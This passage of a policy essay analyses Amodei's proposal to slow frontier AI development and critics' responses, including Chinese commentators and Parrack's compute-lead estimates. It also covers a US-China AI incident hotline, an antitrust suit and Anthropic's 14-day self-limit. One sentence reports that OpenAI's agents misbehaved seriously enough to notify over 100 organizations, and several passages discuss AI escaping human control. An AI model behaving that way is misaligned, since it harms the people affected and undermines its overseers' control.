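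Leavy is right that such rules would be hard to apply to open models. The download figures are weaker support for his conclusion, because China took that lead while American companies were going as fast as they could, though a slowdown could widen the gap. He also treats it as an advantage that an open model can't be recalled, but that is why people who worry about dangerous models want tests before release.

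### Beijing's answer

The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Beijing had called the plan a Cold War script and that China's commerce ministry had described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI." But according to the article it relied on, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation, some days before Amodei published the essay. The ministry was therefore probably replying to the US government. The more direct evidence of a Chinese reaction to the essay comes from three experts whom the Global Times interviewed.

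Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, found the essay contradictory because Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also wanted to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought the motive was commercial, because China's cheap open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure," which makes it more important to policymakers, harder to compete with and more valuable to investors.

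Liu's argument doesn't depend on who published it, though a state newspaper chooses experts who agree with it. He describes how a company could gain by framing the issue as one of security, whether or not it believes in the threat, and Anthropic was then a few weeks from selling shares to the public. American investors made similar accusations. The Global Times cites a BBC report in which Chamath Palihapitiya says that Amodei's case would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. On the other hand, Anthropic had turned away Chinese-owned customers at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei had held much the same view of China when the company was small.

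Xiang's objection is harder to dismiss. Pressure can bring a rival to negotiate, as Amodei could argue it sometimes has in arms control, but only if the rival can end the pressure by agreeing to something. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal.

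Salib and Amodei could support the same chip controls today but disagree about their purpose. If the American government uses the controls to bargain, it has to be willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, which would shorten the American lead. Using them to widen the lead means keeping them whatever China does, which leaves China little reason to slow down.

Some American critics also thought Amodei was making the rivalry worse. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying that he was, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China."

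### Whether the safety case and the China case fit together

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei's essay treats AI in two incompatible ways. It describes AI as something that might escape human control and transform society when the subject is safety, but as an obedient weapon in the hands of an ordinary government when the subject is China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies.

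The charge is partly unfair, because Amodei discussed both the possibility that China loses control of its AI and the possibility that it keeps control and uses the AI against democracies. But American developers could also either keep or lose control of their AI, and building it first offers no protection if they might lose control. The China argument for an American lead therefore depends on the safety work succeeding.

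Bauschard also asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival has more robots in its factories, and a lead on a test might disappear with the next release. He thinks the useful question is whether one side can do something that the other can't detect, counter or recover from, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack. Amodei's example of drones shows the difficulty, because using them takes minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as a good model. Nobody can slow down "by the amount of the lead" without a way to measure it.

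Bauschard's last objection is that the measures could provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar argument in 2024. The slower progress in Amodei's plan would give Beijing less reason to panic, but the plan's openly announced aim of widening the lead over three to five years would give it more.

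A different group of critics cared less about China than about who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and added that Anthropic was winning it. He thought that the industry can't restrain itself, and that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not enough to delay the share offering. The new shareholders will expect growth, so the offering will hardly make slowing down easier, although delaying it would not by itself have made any model safer.

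### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

On October 29 Parrack published the most careful answer to the claim that a slowdown would hand the race to China. He assumed that a slowdown would be good for safety and considered only whether the United States would lose too much of its lead. He concluded that it would not, because although the American lead in research is a few months, the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and China would need years to close that gap.

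A lead in compute becomes a lead in research because AI now does part of the research. With more chips, a lab can run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. The gain is less than proportional, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's when their models are equally capable. Those two numbers fit a square-root rule:

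research speed advantage ≈ √(compute advantage)

By this rule, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab would work about 1.87 times as fast if both used all their compute for research. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with only 29 percent of its compute. If it used 57 percent, twice the Chinese lab's total, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still increase its lead. It could use the other 43 percent for safety, security and customers.

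Parrack thinks the advantage in using AI would be even larger. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, in its economy or, if necessary, its armed forces. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China uses half a unit for research. If the United States used the same amount for research, it would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes only one American lab matches China's research compute. If three competing labs each matched it, the ratio would be 15.

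Parrack also argues that pacing might not delay progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' misbehavior. A steadier company might avoid such setbacks and finish just as soon. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one company during one bad period. His point about espionage is stronger. If China can steal a model or copy it through distillation, the American lead in research could disappear suddenly, and labs could use a slower period to improve their security.

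Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while American labs go on competing with each other. Epoch AI's figures suggest this is a serious concern. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 2 to 3 million H100 chips, while all of China had about 1.7 million. If China put half of its chips into one project, OpenAI would need about 30 to 40 percent of its own to match it. If China put in all of them, OpenAI's research would be only 10 to 35 percent faster than China's by the square-root rule, which leaves little room for caution. But China would have to shut down nearly all its commercial AI to do this, and the American government could respond by getting American labs to combine their work.

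The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. If Chinese labs doubled their compute, an American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its research would be about 1.3 times as fast instead of 1.9 times. The American lab would still have an advantage, but pacing would have to become much milder. This worry is reasonable because in 2026 the government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s before it tightened the rules. Pacing therefore depends more on chip controls than racing does.

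The third is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. If an American lab found itself three months behind and could work 1.9 times as fast, it would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure applies only when both sides have equally capable models. If AI is doing most of the research, the lab with the better model has better researchers, and a small Chinese lead could grow faster than American chips could close it. Amodei's caution about slowing unilaterally makes the most sense in this scenario. The United States could reduce the risk by slowing down in small steps and watching Chinese models closely.

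Parrack's analysis partly supports and partly weakens the case for building American data centers. He argues that the United States has room to put safety first because of its advantage in compute, so a government that wants to slow down should care about keeping its lead in chips and in the power to run them. But he also treats that lead as large enough for the country to give up some of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow permitting is a national emergency.

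### An accord, a hotline and a lawsuit

Less than three weeks after Trump's posts, his administration had taken two modest steps on AI safety. One came during the Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow research, but it could help one government warn the other that an AI system is out of control before the other mistakes the system's behavior for a deliberate attack. Amodei later applauded the hotline. The move shows that an administration committed to winning the AI race could still cooperate with China on a narrow danger.

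On September 29 Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encouraged companies to admit evaluators, similar to the first step Amodei had proposed, but it was voluntary. Trump also promoted building more data centers that day, TechSpot reported.

The accord came two weeks after the president had called the danger a hoax, and it is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that racing with China rules out safety measures. But it didn't include the limits on progress in Amodei's second step, which are the part that could reduce the United States' lead.

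Antitrust law was another obstacle to those limits. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a judge could see an agreement to improve AI more slowly as that kind of restriction. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage further talks.

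Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions of safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Like the exemptions from environmental review that Anthropic proposed in 2025, a waiver would free AI companies from a rule that other industries have to follow. But this time the reason given was the danger of AI, and the aim was to build it more slowly. The risk of abuse is similar, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also use those discussions to keep out newcomers. A law that sets the same limits for everyone would avoid this problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree on limits among themselves.

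### The leaked bill and the second essay

Anthropic had been circulating a draft of such a law in Congress. Politico published it on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. In June Amodei had proposed letting the government block any model that failed its tests, which would have made blocking much easier.

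The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Critics had some reason to be suspicious, because the company had opposed Trump's attempts to block state AI laws, but it had always been willing to accept a federal standard that replaced similar state ones.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined his own five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and create a broader mechanism for pacing the frontier. Amodei was clearer about state laws than the draft had been. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that a federal law should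 be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also thought that companies that obeyed the law should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Amodei briefly addressed the objection that China would win. By Mowshowitz's account, he argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it must weigh the fear of China against the need for safety, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supported three bills aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act. *Build AI in America*, published sixteen months earlier, had not offered the reassurance that the United States could take precautions and stay ahead. By the time Amodei offered it, Cruz, Sacks and Trump had all used the fear of China to argue against regulation.

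Anthropic also tried out a small limit on its own pace. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says that Amodei is slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that Claude might reach a critical level after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

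Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step. It may help test whether a company can obey such a rule and whether an outsider can check it. But it gains very little time compared with the year or two he had asked for in September, or even with a lead of several months. Competition with OpenAI and Google, neither of which had to observe the same wait, is a more likely reason for choosing 14 days than China. China can't be the reason, because American models would still have been ahead after a month's wait.

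### A pause only if China joins

Amodei more firmly opposed stopping altogether. In the November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A week later, on December 7, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause on frontier development if it was part of a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China. He warned against American delays that China did not match.

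The two statements are more consistent than they sound. He had set the same condition in June, and he thinks a pause is infeasible largely because he doubts that China would agree to one and let others check its compliance. Someone who thought a pause undesirable in itself would not support one even if China did both, so his position seems to depend mostly on China.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to reverse the order. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough and an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If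 the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume their research but go as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland's fallback is close to Amodei's main plan. They disagree about whether the United States should first risk part of its lead to find out what China would do. If the lead is six months, a three-month pause would use up half of it. Amodei thinks that is too much to risk on a government he doesn't trust. Lifland thinks Beijing has no reason to believe American talk of restraint while American companies are racing, and Amodei's promise to widen the lead gives it another reason to doubt that talk.

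Amodei's condition also lets Beijing block an American pause. If Chinese leaders refuse to join a freeze or to let inspectors into their data centers, American companies will not pause either, however dangerous their models become, unless Anthropic decides that safe AI is impossible or Congress makes them stop.
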